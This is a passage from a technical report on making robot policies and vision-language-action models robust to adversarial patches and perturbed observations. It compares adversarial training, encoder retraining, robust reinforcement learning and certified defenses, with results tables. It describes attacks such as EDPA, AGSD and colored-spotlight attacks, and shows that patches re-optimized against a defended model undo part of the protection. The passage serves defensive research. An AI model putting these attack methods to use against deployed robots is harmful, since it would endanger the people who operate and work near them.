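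The planners also differ in how many candidate paths they consider and how they score them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation. That would require training the same planner with and without augmentation, then optimizing a new patch against each version. Even training on worst-case noise did not reliably protect Pavlitskaya and colleagues' car detector against patches, which gives some reason for pessimism about augmentation.

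Randomly changing the images during driving didn't reliably help either. Bouzidi and colleagues applied color changes, smoothing or random noise to the attacked images before the planner received them. Smoothing worked best on DiffusionDrive, where it cut the collision rate from 44.29% to 27.15%. On GTRS-DP and GTRS-Aug, none of the three changed the rate by more than about three percentage points. The linear example suggests that noise does so little because it adds a small shift but leaves the attacker's large one in place. The team did not adapt the attack to these changes.

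### Preparing a model for masks

Augmentation is better suited to preparing a model for a masking defense such as CertVLA, which depends on the model's outputs staying stable when masks hide parts of the image. The defender chooses the masks from a short list, so developers can train the model on the same masks that will be used in deployment. They can't train it on every patch an attacker might use, because there are too many possible patterns.

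Lu and colleagues used this when they retrained OpenVLA on masked images for CertVLA. The retraining makes the model more likely to pass the checks the certificate depends on, but by itself it guarantees nothing about patches.

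## Adversarial training on robots

Adversarial training, like domain randomization, changes the images a model learns from, but the developer searches for the changes that harm the model most instead of picking them at random. In early tests, this made robots noticeably worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer versions for VLAs reduce ordinary task performance much less in simulation, though new patches optimized against the retrained models still undo part of the gain in robustness.

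### The worst allowed change

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ: average over *i* of [max over |μ| ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + μ; θ), *y*ᵢ)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x*ᵢ is a training image with correct output *y*ᵢ, *L* is the loss, and μ is a change that shifts no pixel value by more than ε. The objective scores each image separately, so it doesn't measure how errors build up during a rollout. Robust reinforcement learning instead trains on the reward for a whole task.

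Finding the maximum is called the inner search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

μ = ε × sign(slope of *L* at *x*ᵢ).

This method finds the exact worst case in the previous section's linear example. A real network's slopes change as the input changes, so an iterative version, I-FGSM, takes *k* steps of size ε/*k* and recalculates the slopes after each. Every step needs another pass through the network, so training with four steps takes roughly five times as long.

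Even many steps can miss the worst change. Interval bound propagation avoids this by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can produce, and from these ranges an upper limit on the loss. The three quantities are related as follows:

loss found by the search ≤ true worst loss ≤ calculated limit.

Training against an upper limit on the worst-case loss can give a proof of robustness. But the ranges of possible values tend to widen from layer to layer, so the limit can be far above the true worst-case loss, and training then restricts the model more than necessary.

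### Making a digital patch stand in for a printed one

For patches, the inner search changes the pattern δ inside a bounded region instead of shifting every pixel slightly. A pattern optimized for one exact position may stop working when the camera moves. Attackers therefore optimize it over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximize over δ: average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, δ)), *y*),

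where each *t* is a random combination of position, angle, size and lighting. A pattern that scores well on this average is more likely to survive printing and a moving camera. A defender can train on the same simulated views.

In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated the patch by up to 30° in either direction, placed it anywhere in the image, and slightly varied the perspective and lighting. They also changed its size by up to 10%, which covers a camera that moves only about a tenth closer or farther away. But a sticker appears four times as wide when a wrist camera approaches it from 40 cm to 10 cm.

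### A robot that follows a person

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a meter. One network processes camera images to detect hand gestures that switch the robot on or off. Another turns lidar scans into one of seven movement commands.

The team trained the gesture network on images that FGSM had altered by at most 1 or 2 parts in 255, too little for people to see. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios without an attack and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off.

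| Largest change in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy on training images with that change | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.7% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

The stronger training made the robot perform much worse and added very little protection against attack. About 45% of the gesture images show the "idle" gesture, so a network that always predicted "idle" would have done better under attack than the network in the last row. The team retrained only the last few layers, so the training may have been unable to change the features that the attack exploited.

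For the lidar network, the team used interval bound propagation to guarantee that the robot never drives forward when something is within 20 cm. The stricter versions of the rule cover more scans.

| When the robot must not drive forward | Accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighboring rays under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One ray under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
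| One ray under 20 cm, wider range for the others | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Without the rule, an attacker could make the network choose "forward" when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The rule prevented this but also caused failures in ordinary driving, such as in a narrow hallway. With the first two versions of the rule, the robot failed only while moving forward, near the rule's limit. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues call such errors conditional, because they occur only in particular situations. The gesture errors, by contrast, were spread across the scenarios.

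The strictest network probably never output a command to drive forward. Three of the seven commands move the robot forward, and the data contain all seven about equally often. A network that never output those three could be right at most about 4/7 of the time, or 57.1%, and this one was right 57.3% of the time on its training data.

### Larger networks and closed-loop driving

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had resolved this tradeoff. They trained 456 models, including larger networks, vision transformers and networks with smoother activation functions. Some were trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs.

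In the driving test, networks with 0.4 to 7.7 million weights steered a simulated car using camera images. The team trained them with I-FGSM and changes of up to 8/255. Each network then drove 200 times in summer and winter, the conditions in its training data, and 200 times in autumn and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. After adversarial training with the larger changes, no network drove safely even in these familiar conditions, although the largest network and the vision transformer performed best. Adversarial training also worsened driving in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. These drives contained no attack, so they show how much the training harmed normal driving but not how well it protects against attacks.

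The table shows accuracy on the gesture task for new images without an attack, and for images from the original collection with changes of up to 8/255. ViT-Small and ViT-Large are vision transformers with 22 and 304 million weights. The last column gives the share of images that would have to be under attack for each network to match the ordinary ViT-Small's overall accuracy.

| Network and training | Without attack | Under attack | Break-even share |
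|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% | |
| ResNet50, changes up to 1/255 | 86.1% | 18.9% | 31% |
| ResNet50, changes up to 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% | 25% |
| ViT-Small, up to 4/255, weight perturbation | 85.5% | 58.3% | 13% |
| ViT-Large, up to 8/255, weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% | 5.5% |

Adversarial training failed on ResNet101, even though it is larger than ResNet50. After training with changes of up to 4/255, ResNet101 scored 41.5% without an attack and 44.4% with one. A network that always answers "idle" would score about the same, and no attack could change its answer.

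### How often attacks must happen

If the training costs *C* percentage points of accuracy without an attack and gains *G* points under attack, it improves the average when the share of attacked images, *q*, satisfies

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

Lechner, Amini and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. If the loss were ten times the gain, adversarial training would raise overall accuracy only when more than 91% of images were under attack. In their gesture results, however, ViT-Large loses only 5.2 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 88.9 points on attacked ones.

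Lechner, Amini and colleagues mostly compare the loss in accuracy with the single-digit improvements from the newer methods, not with the whole gain in robustness. Even by that comparison, the loss is sometimes well below ten times the improvement. For the lidar robot with the one-ray rule, a wider network raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5%, while the best network of the same width without the rule scored 85.7%. The remaining loss of 7.2 points is about three times the 2.2-point improvement.

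The break-even share also depends on how much damage each error does. If an error under attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the 25% in the table would fall to about 3%. But a defense can reduce average damage and still make a robot too inaccurate to be useful. The 2021 trials suggested that gesture control needs a validation accuracy above 90%. An operator who has to repeat every third gesture will probably switch the defense off, however harmful an attack might be.

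### Retraining only the visual encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, reported a much smaller loss. Their attack, EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack), optimizes a patch to move the features from a VLA's visual encoder away from those of the clean image and to disrupt their match with the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the VLA's, and doesn't need to know what kind of arm the VLA controls.

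The defense retrains the encoder to give the same features with and without the patch, and leaves the rest of the VLA unchanged. If *E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* the retrained one, *v* a clean image and *v*′ the same image with a patch, the training minimizes

½ |*E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)|² + ½ |*E*(*v*′) − *E*₀(*v*)|².

The first term preserves the clean features, and the second pulls the patched features toward them. EDPA keeps improving the patch during training and restarts it from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder sees many patterns.

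The table shows OpenVLA's success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The training did not use UADA or UPA patches.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

The retraining removed almost all the harm from random patches but much less of the harm from optimized ones. Under EDPA, success ranged from 60.6% on the Spatial suite to 8.8% on Long.

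Without a patch, success fell by an average of 1.5 points after adversarial training. It fell by 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object, but rose by 4.1 on Goal. The average loss may be larger than 1.5 points. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured the original model again, it succeeded in 76.8% of rollouts, which would make the loss about 3.5 points. Adversarial training would raise overall success if more than about 4% of rollouts were attacked, using the lower estimate of the loss, or about 9%, using the higher one.

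### New patches against the retrained model

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimized the EDPA patches again after retraining the encoder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, did optimize patches again after retraining, for OpenVLA-OFT. This model uses one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist, and they put a separate patch in each camera's image.

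| Encoder and patches | Success on Goal | Success on Long |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no patches | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Retrained, no patches | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Original, patches optimized against it | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Retrained, the same patches | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| Retrained, new patches optimized against it | 85.4% | 43.8% |

On Long, the defense looked almost complete when tested against the old patches, but the new ones caused more than half of the rollouts to fail. The retrained model still did far better than the original, and its score without patches fell by less than one point.

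Xu and colleagues' retraining gave OpenVLA little protection against AGSD, an attack with a different aim. Zhang, Yin and colleagues designed AGSD to make a VLA attend more to the patch when it generates actions. Under this attack, the retrained OpenVLA succeeded in an average of 3.4% of rollouts.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also developed SARF, a defense against AGSD. Like the earlier defense, SARF retrains only the encoder, but it also trains the model to keep its attention where it would be without a patch. After this retraining, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of rollouts without a patch and 71.4% with an AGSD patch optimized against the retrained model.

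That is the best result for a retrained VLA so far, but SARF trains against the adaptive attack's main aim. An attacker could instead optimize a new patch to change the arm's movements, as UADA does. SARF withstood UADA patches, with a success rate of 73.2%, but the team describes a new patch against the defended model only for AGSD. Largely the same group of researchers ran the AGSD tests of both defenses, and they call for adaptive attacks by outsiders.

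Retraining takes 50,000 steps for each model, and developers often have a separate model for each group of tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that they could reuse the changes that retraining had made to the encoder's weights for Spatial and Object by averaging them and adding the average to the models for Goal and Long. The two sets of changes had little in common, so averaging shrank them, and the team scaled the average back up to the typical size of the original changes. Against newly optimized patches, the Goal model succeeded in 81.2% of rollouts and the Long model in 46.6%, about as well as with their own retraining. This works only if the models share the same architecture and starting weights.

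### Printed patches on real arms

Both teams also tested printed patches on a PiPER arm, with 100 trials per task and condition. The table shows success rates averaged over four tasks for EDPA and three for AGSD.

| Printed patch | Original, no patch | Original, patch | Xu and colleagues' retraining, patch | Team's own method, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 45.8% (reused changes) |
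| AGSD | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% (SARF) |

Xu and colleagues' retraining worked much better against the printed AGSD patch than against the digital one, probably because printing and changing viewpoints weakened the patch. Neither team reports printing a new patch optimized against the retrained models, so these success rates are upper bounds. The trials show that retraining helps on real hardware, but not whether it makes the arms worse when there is no patch, because neither team reports that test.

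Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on another real arm, an FR5, under four kinds of disturbance, but none was an optimized patch. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π₀'s when both learned from 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher when both learned from 100.

### Why the newer training seems to cost less

Model size may be part of the reason. In the gesture task, adversarial training with weight perturbation didn't reduce ViT-Large's accuracy compared with ordinary training. The driving networks that failed were far smaller than ViT-Large, while OpenVLA, with 7 billion weights, is larger.

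The type of attack matters too. Faint noise changes the whole image, whereas the patches in these tests cover about 5% of it, so a model can learn to ignore the patch and use the rest. But patch training can still have drawbacks, as it did for Pavlitskaya and colleagues' car detector on one of its two datasets.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who removed the term in SARF's training that keeps clean features close to the original ones. Failures without a patch then rose from 14.4% to 31.6% on Spatial. The standard adversarial objective has no such term. Retraining only the encoder may also help, because it leaves the part that chooses actions unchanged, but none of these studies compared it with retraining the whole VLA.

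The tests may also have missed some of the performance lost through adversarial training. Lechner, Amini and colleagues tried their driving networks in unfamiliar seasons and at night, while the VLA studies measured nominal performance only on the standard LIBERO tasks. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, show how misleading those tasks can be. To protect SmolVLA, a small VLA, from an attacker who shines a colored spotlight on the workspace, they trained it with random color changes because they thought the inner search would take too much computation. Their method is therefore closer to domain randomization.

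In simulation, training with changes to all color properties seemed to do little harm to success without an attack on two of three LIBERO suites. On Object, that success rate was 89.8%, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. But the model also succeeded in 90.5% of rollouts with gray images, so it had learned to ignore color. This loss of color sensitivity became obvious on a real arm that had to choose between a red and a blue ball. Each figure comes from 80 trials.

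| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All color properties changed | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

When training varied all color properties, including hue, about 90% of the failures in normal light came from picking up the wrong ball. Varying only brightness and saturation solved this and even improved performance in normal light. For π₀.₅, which often confused the colors even after ordinary training, the same method raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0% and had little effect in normal light. Watanabe and colleagues did not test an attacker who adjusts the light while the arm moves.

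An encoder trained to ignore patches could similarly miss things that a robot needs to see, such as printed labels. The studies of patch training didn't test for this.

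## Robust reinforcement learning and lost nominal return

Adversarial training can also cover a whole task instead of single images. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to collect more reward. Robust RL adds an attacker during training. The resulting robot is often slower or more hesitant when nobody attacks. Some of this lost performance is a sensible response to the threat, and some comes from imperfect training.

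### An attacker who changes only the observations

A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action from an observation. Its return is the total reward from one attempt at the task. Later rewards often count for less:

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The nominal return is the average when nobody attacks.

Huan Zhang and others introduced the usual model of an attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in 2020. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which, at each step, an attacker ν shows the policy a false observation ν(*s*) of the true state *s*. No number in the observation differs from its true value by more than ε. The policy acts on the false observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. If a robot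 sees a wall 20 cm farther away than it is, the robot still hits the wall at its actual position.

Training then aims for

max over policies π of [min over attackers ν of the average return of π under ν].

This max-min objective assumes that an attack always happens and that the attacker is perfect. Finding the perfect attacker is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in general, so every training method uses an approximation.

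### A fast route and a slow route

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route returns 10, or −20 if an attacker deceives the policy. The slow route always returns 6. The worst cases are −20 and 6, so the max-min policy always takes the slow route and gives up 4 whenever nobody attacks.

If deception happens with probability *q*, the fast route returns on average

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*.

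The fast route's average return is more than 6 as long as *q* is below 4/30, or 13.3%. If the robot is deceived on one trip in a hundred, the fast route averages 9.7. If a deceived policy returned −200 instead of −20, the fast route would be better only while *q* is below 1.9%. The value of *q* is also not fixed, because an attacker who learns that every robot takes the fast route has more reason to put a patch there.

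Cautious policies also tend to choose the same action over a wider range of observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) illustrates this with a machine whose wear rises from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterward, and the best policy repairs it once the wear reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 6 and the true wear is 7, an attacker can prevent the repair by lowering the reading by a little over 1. With a threshold of 4, the attacker would have to lower it by more than 3, but the owner would pay for more repairs.

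Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* that a policy that takes the same action whatever it observes loses no return when its observations are falsified. This extreme form of robustness is useless, as with the gesture network that always outputs "idle". A small gap between nominal and attacked return therefore means little unless both are high.

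### Regularization, learned attackers and noise

Policy regularization adds a penalty during training when the policy would act differently on slightly different observations. It rests on a theorem that limits the lost return by how much the action probabilities can change. In the version that Nie and colleagues prove, with γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about

14,000 × largest reward × √*D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. But with this γ, the return always lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so the theorem says nothing useful unless *D* is below about 0.0002. Regularization can still work well, but experiments have to show it.

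A second approach trains an attacker alongside the policy. In ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries), the attacker is an RL model that learns to lower the policy's return, and training alternates between the two. This can train the policy against attacks that do damage only several steps later, but it needs extra computation and many more trial runs.

Policy smoothing adds random noise to every observation, both during training and in use. Its main advantage is that it allows a proof about the return.

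Nie and colleagues' method, SortRL, instead changes the network so that no action's score can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the best action scores 0.50 and the next best 0.46, an attacker has to change some pixel by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255, before the second can overtake the first. SortRL learns by copying an ordinary policy's choices while widening the gap between the top two scores.

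The table shows average returns in three Atari video games. The attack changes each pixel in every frame by up to 5/255. DQN is a common RL method, and SA-DQN is a regularized version of it. RADIAL trains using calculated limits on what an attacker could do.

| Training | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attack | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, attack | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, attack |
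|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 43,390 | 0 | 1,326 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 27.7 | 45,870 | 3,350 | 1,238 | 1,130 |
| RADIAL | 33.2 | 29.1 | 44,495 | 23,820 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
| SortRL | 33.9 | 33.9 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 1,324 | 1,318 |

The attack is designed only to change the current action, so one designed to do the most damage over the whole game could push the returns lower. SortRL's proof covers more than 99.6% of its actions in these games, but for changes of 1/255 rather than 5/255.

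### When an attack raises the return

A robot can earn a high return under attack and still be unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated robots to run fast without exceeding a speed limit or leaving a lane. They counted violations separately instead of reducing the reward. The best policy runs right at the limit, so a slight change in its observations can make it exceed the limit.

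One of their attackers picks the false observation that leads to the highest expected reward. This is harmful because the robot gets the extra reward by breaking the speed limit. The next table shows the effect on three policies, the last of which was trained against a different attacker that tries to maximize violations. Both attackers use learned estimates of an action's later consequences, but unlike ATLA's attacker, neither is an RL model.

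| Robot and training | Return, no attack | Return, attack | Violation cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, ordinary | 560.9 | 625.1 | 184.1 |
| Car, regularized | 534.3 | 566.5 | 11.8 |
| Car, trained against an attacker | 505.8 | 549.1 | 0.02 |
| Ant, ordinary | 703.1 | 714.4 | 120.7 |
| Ant, regularized | 699.7 | 723.5 | 122.7 |
| Ant, trained against an attacker | 615.4 | 675.9 | 5.3 |

Every one of these policies earned a higher return under attack, so return alone would make the attack look beneficial. Regularization helped the car but not the four-legged "ant". Training with random noise did not help the car, whose violation cost under attack stayed at 183.9.

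Training against an attacker worked best but lowered the nominal return in all six of the team's tasks, by 10% for the car above and by 56% for a drone that had to fly in a circle.

### How much of the loss is necessary

The nominal loss has two parts:

loss = (best ordinary policy − best robust policy) + (best robust policy − trained policy),

with each policy measured when nobody attacks. The first part is the caution that the threat justifies, which is 4 in the route example. The second is a failure of training. Nobody knows the best robust policy for a realistic task, but comparisons can show that a loss was avoidable.

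SA-DQN lost 3.9 points of nominal return in Freeway. SortRL lost none and did better under attack, so SA-DQN's loss wasn't necessary to defend against the threat. An older method, RS-DQN, scored 12,107 in RoadRunner and 239 in BankHeist without an attack, losses of 72% and 82%. Later methods withstand the same attacks with almost no nominal loss, so nearly all of RS-DQN's loss came from poor training.

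The car's loss looks more justified. It gave up 55 points compared with the ordinary policy, and the attack then raised its return by 43 points with almost no violations. It seems to have kept just enough margin below the speed limit to absorb the attack. The drone gave up 397 points, but the attack that maximizes violations raised its return by only 84. When Liu and colleagues trained it against the reward-seeking attacker instead, its nominal return was 48 points higher, and its violation cost under the worse of the two attacks fell from 11.2 to 6.8. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the 48 points may be partly chance, but they suggest that the first policy was more cautious than necessary. Liu and colleagues warn that this training can be unstable on complex tasks.

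### Certified returns

Policy smoothing adds random noise to the policy's observations and gives a lower bound on the return under every attack up to a certain size. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the noisy observations look nearly the same with and without the attack, so the policy's behavior can't change much.

Let *p* be the probability that the smoothed policy reaches a given score when nobody attacks, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The attack's total size τ is the square root of the sum of all its squared changes, over every observation in the attempt. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use the result that under any attack of size τ, the policy still reaches the score with a probability of at least

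Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − τ/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose the policy scores at least 180 in 95% of attempts. Under an attack with τ = σ, it does so in at least 74% of attempts, and with τ = 2σ in at least 36%. If scores are never negative, the average return is then at least 133 or 65. Applying the formula to many scores at once gives a better bound.

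More noise makes τ/σ smaller, but it also hides more of the scene and lowers *p*. The noise stays on when nobody attacks, so *p* is lower then too.

A certified return can also be low because the proof is loose. The defender has to estimate *p* from trial runs and allow for sampling error. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, a standard method subtracts 1.4 percentage points from the estimate, even if every run reached the score. At τ = σ, the certificate then guarantees only an 89% chance of reaching the score. A million runs that all reached it would raise this to 98% without any change to the policy. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bound in another way, by using the whole distribution of returns instead of separate thresholds, and also gets higher certified returns from smoothed policies without retraining them.

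CAMP (Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy) adds noise during training, as earlier methods did, but also penalizes the policy when its best and second-best actions have similar values, because a small change could then reverse their order. Adding this penalty to ordinary RL made the network overestimate how good its actions were, so Wang and colleagues train one network in the usual way and a second to imitate its choices while widening the gap between the top two values.

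CAMP certified up to twice the return of noise training alone, with the largest gain in Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. Gains were smaller in games with image observations. CAMP works only when the policy chooses from a list of actions, so it doesn't suit a robot arm with continuous commands. Training took about twice as long in most tasks.

When Wang and colleagues left out the noise, CAMP scored 200.0 and 195.8 in two versions of Cartpole, compared with 199.9 and 199.5 for ordinary training. The penalty alone therefore lowers return only slightly. But a certified policy has to run with noise, so these scores don't measure how much nominal return it loses.

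### Training a policy to dislike risk

Between the average and the worst case there is a middle course, which is to make the policy dislike uncertain returns. Li and colleagues score a random return *X* as

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β*X*)),

with β below zero. For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so it subtracts something for risk. Take the fast route with a 5% chance of deception, which returns 8.5 on average. At β = −0.02 its score is 8.0, and the policy still prefers it to the slow route's 6. At β = −0.1 the score drops to 3.3, and the policy takes the slow route.

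Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and calculated certified bounds for them. In a simulated moon landing, the certified average return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Cartpole and the machine-repair problem showed the same pattern. Some caution makes a policy harder to mislead, but in the repair problem, too much makes it repair the machine so early that the extra cost outweighs the benefit. The gains over ordinary training were clearest for large attacks.

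The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues adopt this assumption from earlier work and argue that an early error affects everything that follows. But a lander may be most vulnerable just before it touches down, and the bounds may not hold for attacks on later observations.

### Why these bounds do not cover patches

All these certificates limit the size of the change, so they don't cover a patch that may change its pixels arbitrarily. The Atari images in the CAMP tests have 84 × 84 pixels. A patch that covers 5% of one image and shifts each of its pixels by half the brightness range has a size of

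0.5 × √353 ≈ 9.4.

CAMP's gains in Freeway were clearest for attacks with a total size of 0.15 to 0.4 over the whole game. Turning a single pixel from black to white in one frame is an attack of size 1. With the strongest noise in those tests, σ = 0.1, the formula would give a practically zero chance of reaching any score under that attack.

Patch certificates such as PatchCleanser's assume the attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but to any colors. The closest equivalent in RL would be a limit on how many inputs the attacker changes. Mu and colleagues provide a certificate under that kind of limit, but only for attacks on the policy's actions, not its observations.

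### Setting a limit on the loss

Developers can decide in advance how much nominal return they are willing to lose. A lexicographic objective ranks the goals instead of adding them up. Training first finds the best nominal return *J*\*, then looks for the most robust policy π that satisfies

*J*\* − *J*(π) ≤ *k*,

where *k* is the permitted loss. In the route example, *k* = 1 rules out the slow route, and the method would have to find a safer way of driving the fast one. If there is none, the robot stays vulnerable, but its owner has at least chosen that trade-off knowingly.

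Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a target without stepping into lava or hitting moving obstacles. They aimed to keep 99% of the best return. The table compares their method with ordinary and regularized training, with and without random noise in the observations.

| Task | Ordinary: clean / noisy | Regularized: clean / noisy | Lexicographic: clean / noisy |
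|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the lava | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Lava crossing | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.91 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.77 |

The lexicographic policies lost at most 0.02 on clean observations. They had an advantage because they trained with the same kind of noise used in the test. With a different kind of training noise, they scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 on the noisy observations, still better than regularization. But the noise was random, not chosen by an attacker.

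### Certifying safety and leaving speed alone

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that attacks are rare and that the priority during one is to avoid a crash, not to arrive on time. They therefore maximize the nominal return and certify only safety under attack. Liu and colleagues also treat safety separately, but they maximize the return under attack, which may explain some of their loss of nominal return.

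Suppose a deceived robot on the fast route only takes a detour and earns a return of 2. A max-min policy would still choose the slow route, because 2 is less than the slow route's return of 6. A policy with a separate safety rule would take the fast route, because the rule forbids accidents but not delays. If deception led to a crash instead, both policies would avoid the fast route.

Wu and colleagues split the driving model into a network that finds the other cars in the image and a policy that acts on their positions. To certify a stretch of driving, their program works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, simulates all of them and checks whether any sequence ends in a collision or near miss. Four possible actions over ten steps allow over a million sequences, but an attacker limited to small changes can usually cause only one or two actions at each step, so the program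 had to explore less than 0.01% of the possibilities.

In three simulated highway scenarios, a policy without adversarial training earned a high nominal return but almost no certified safety. The best version trained on both the final decisions and the estimated positions of the other cars, and had good certificates and a high nominal return in all three scenarios. The certificates cover only 5 to 15 decisions from a known starting point and require a simulator that correctly predicts the result of each action. In the main tests, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, so the certificates would not cover a printed patch on the car ahead.
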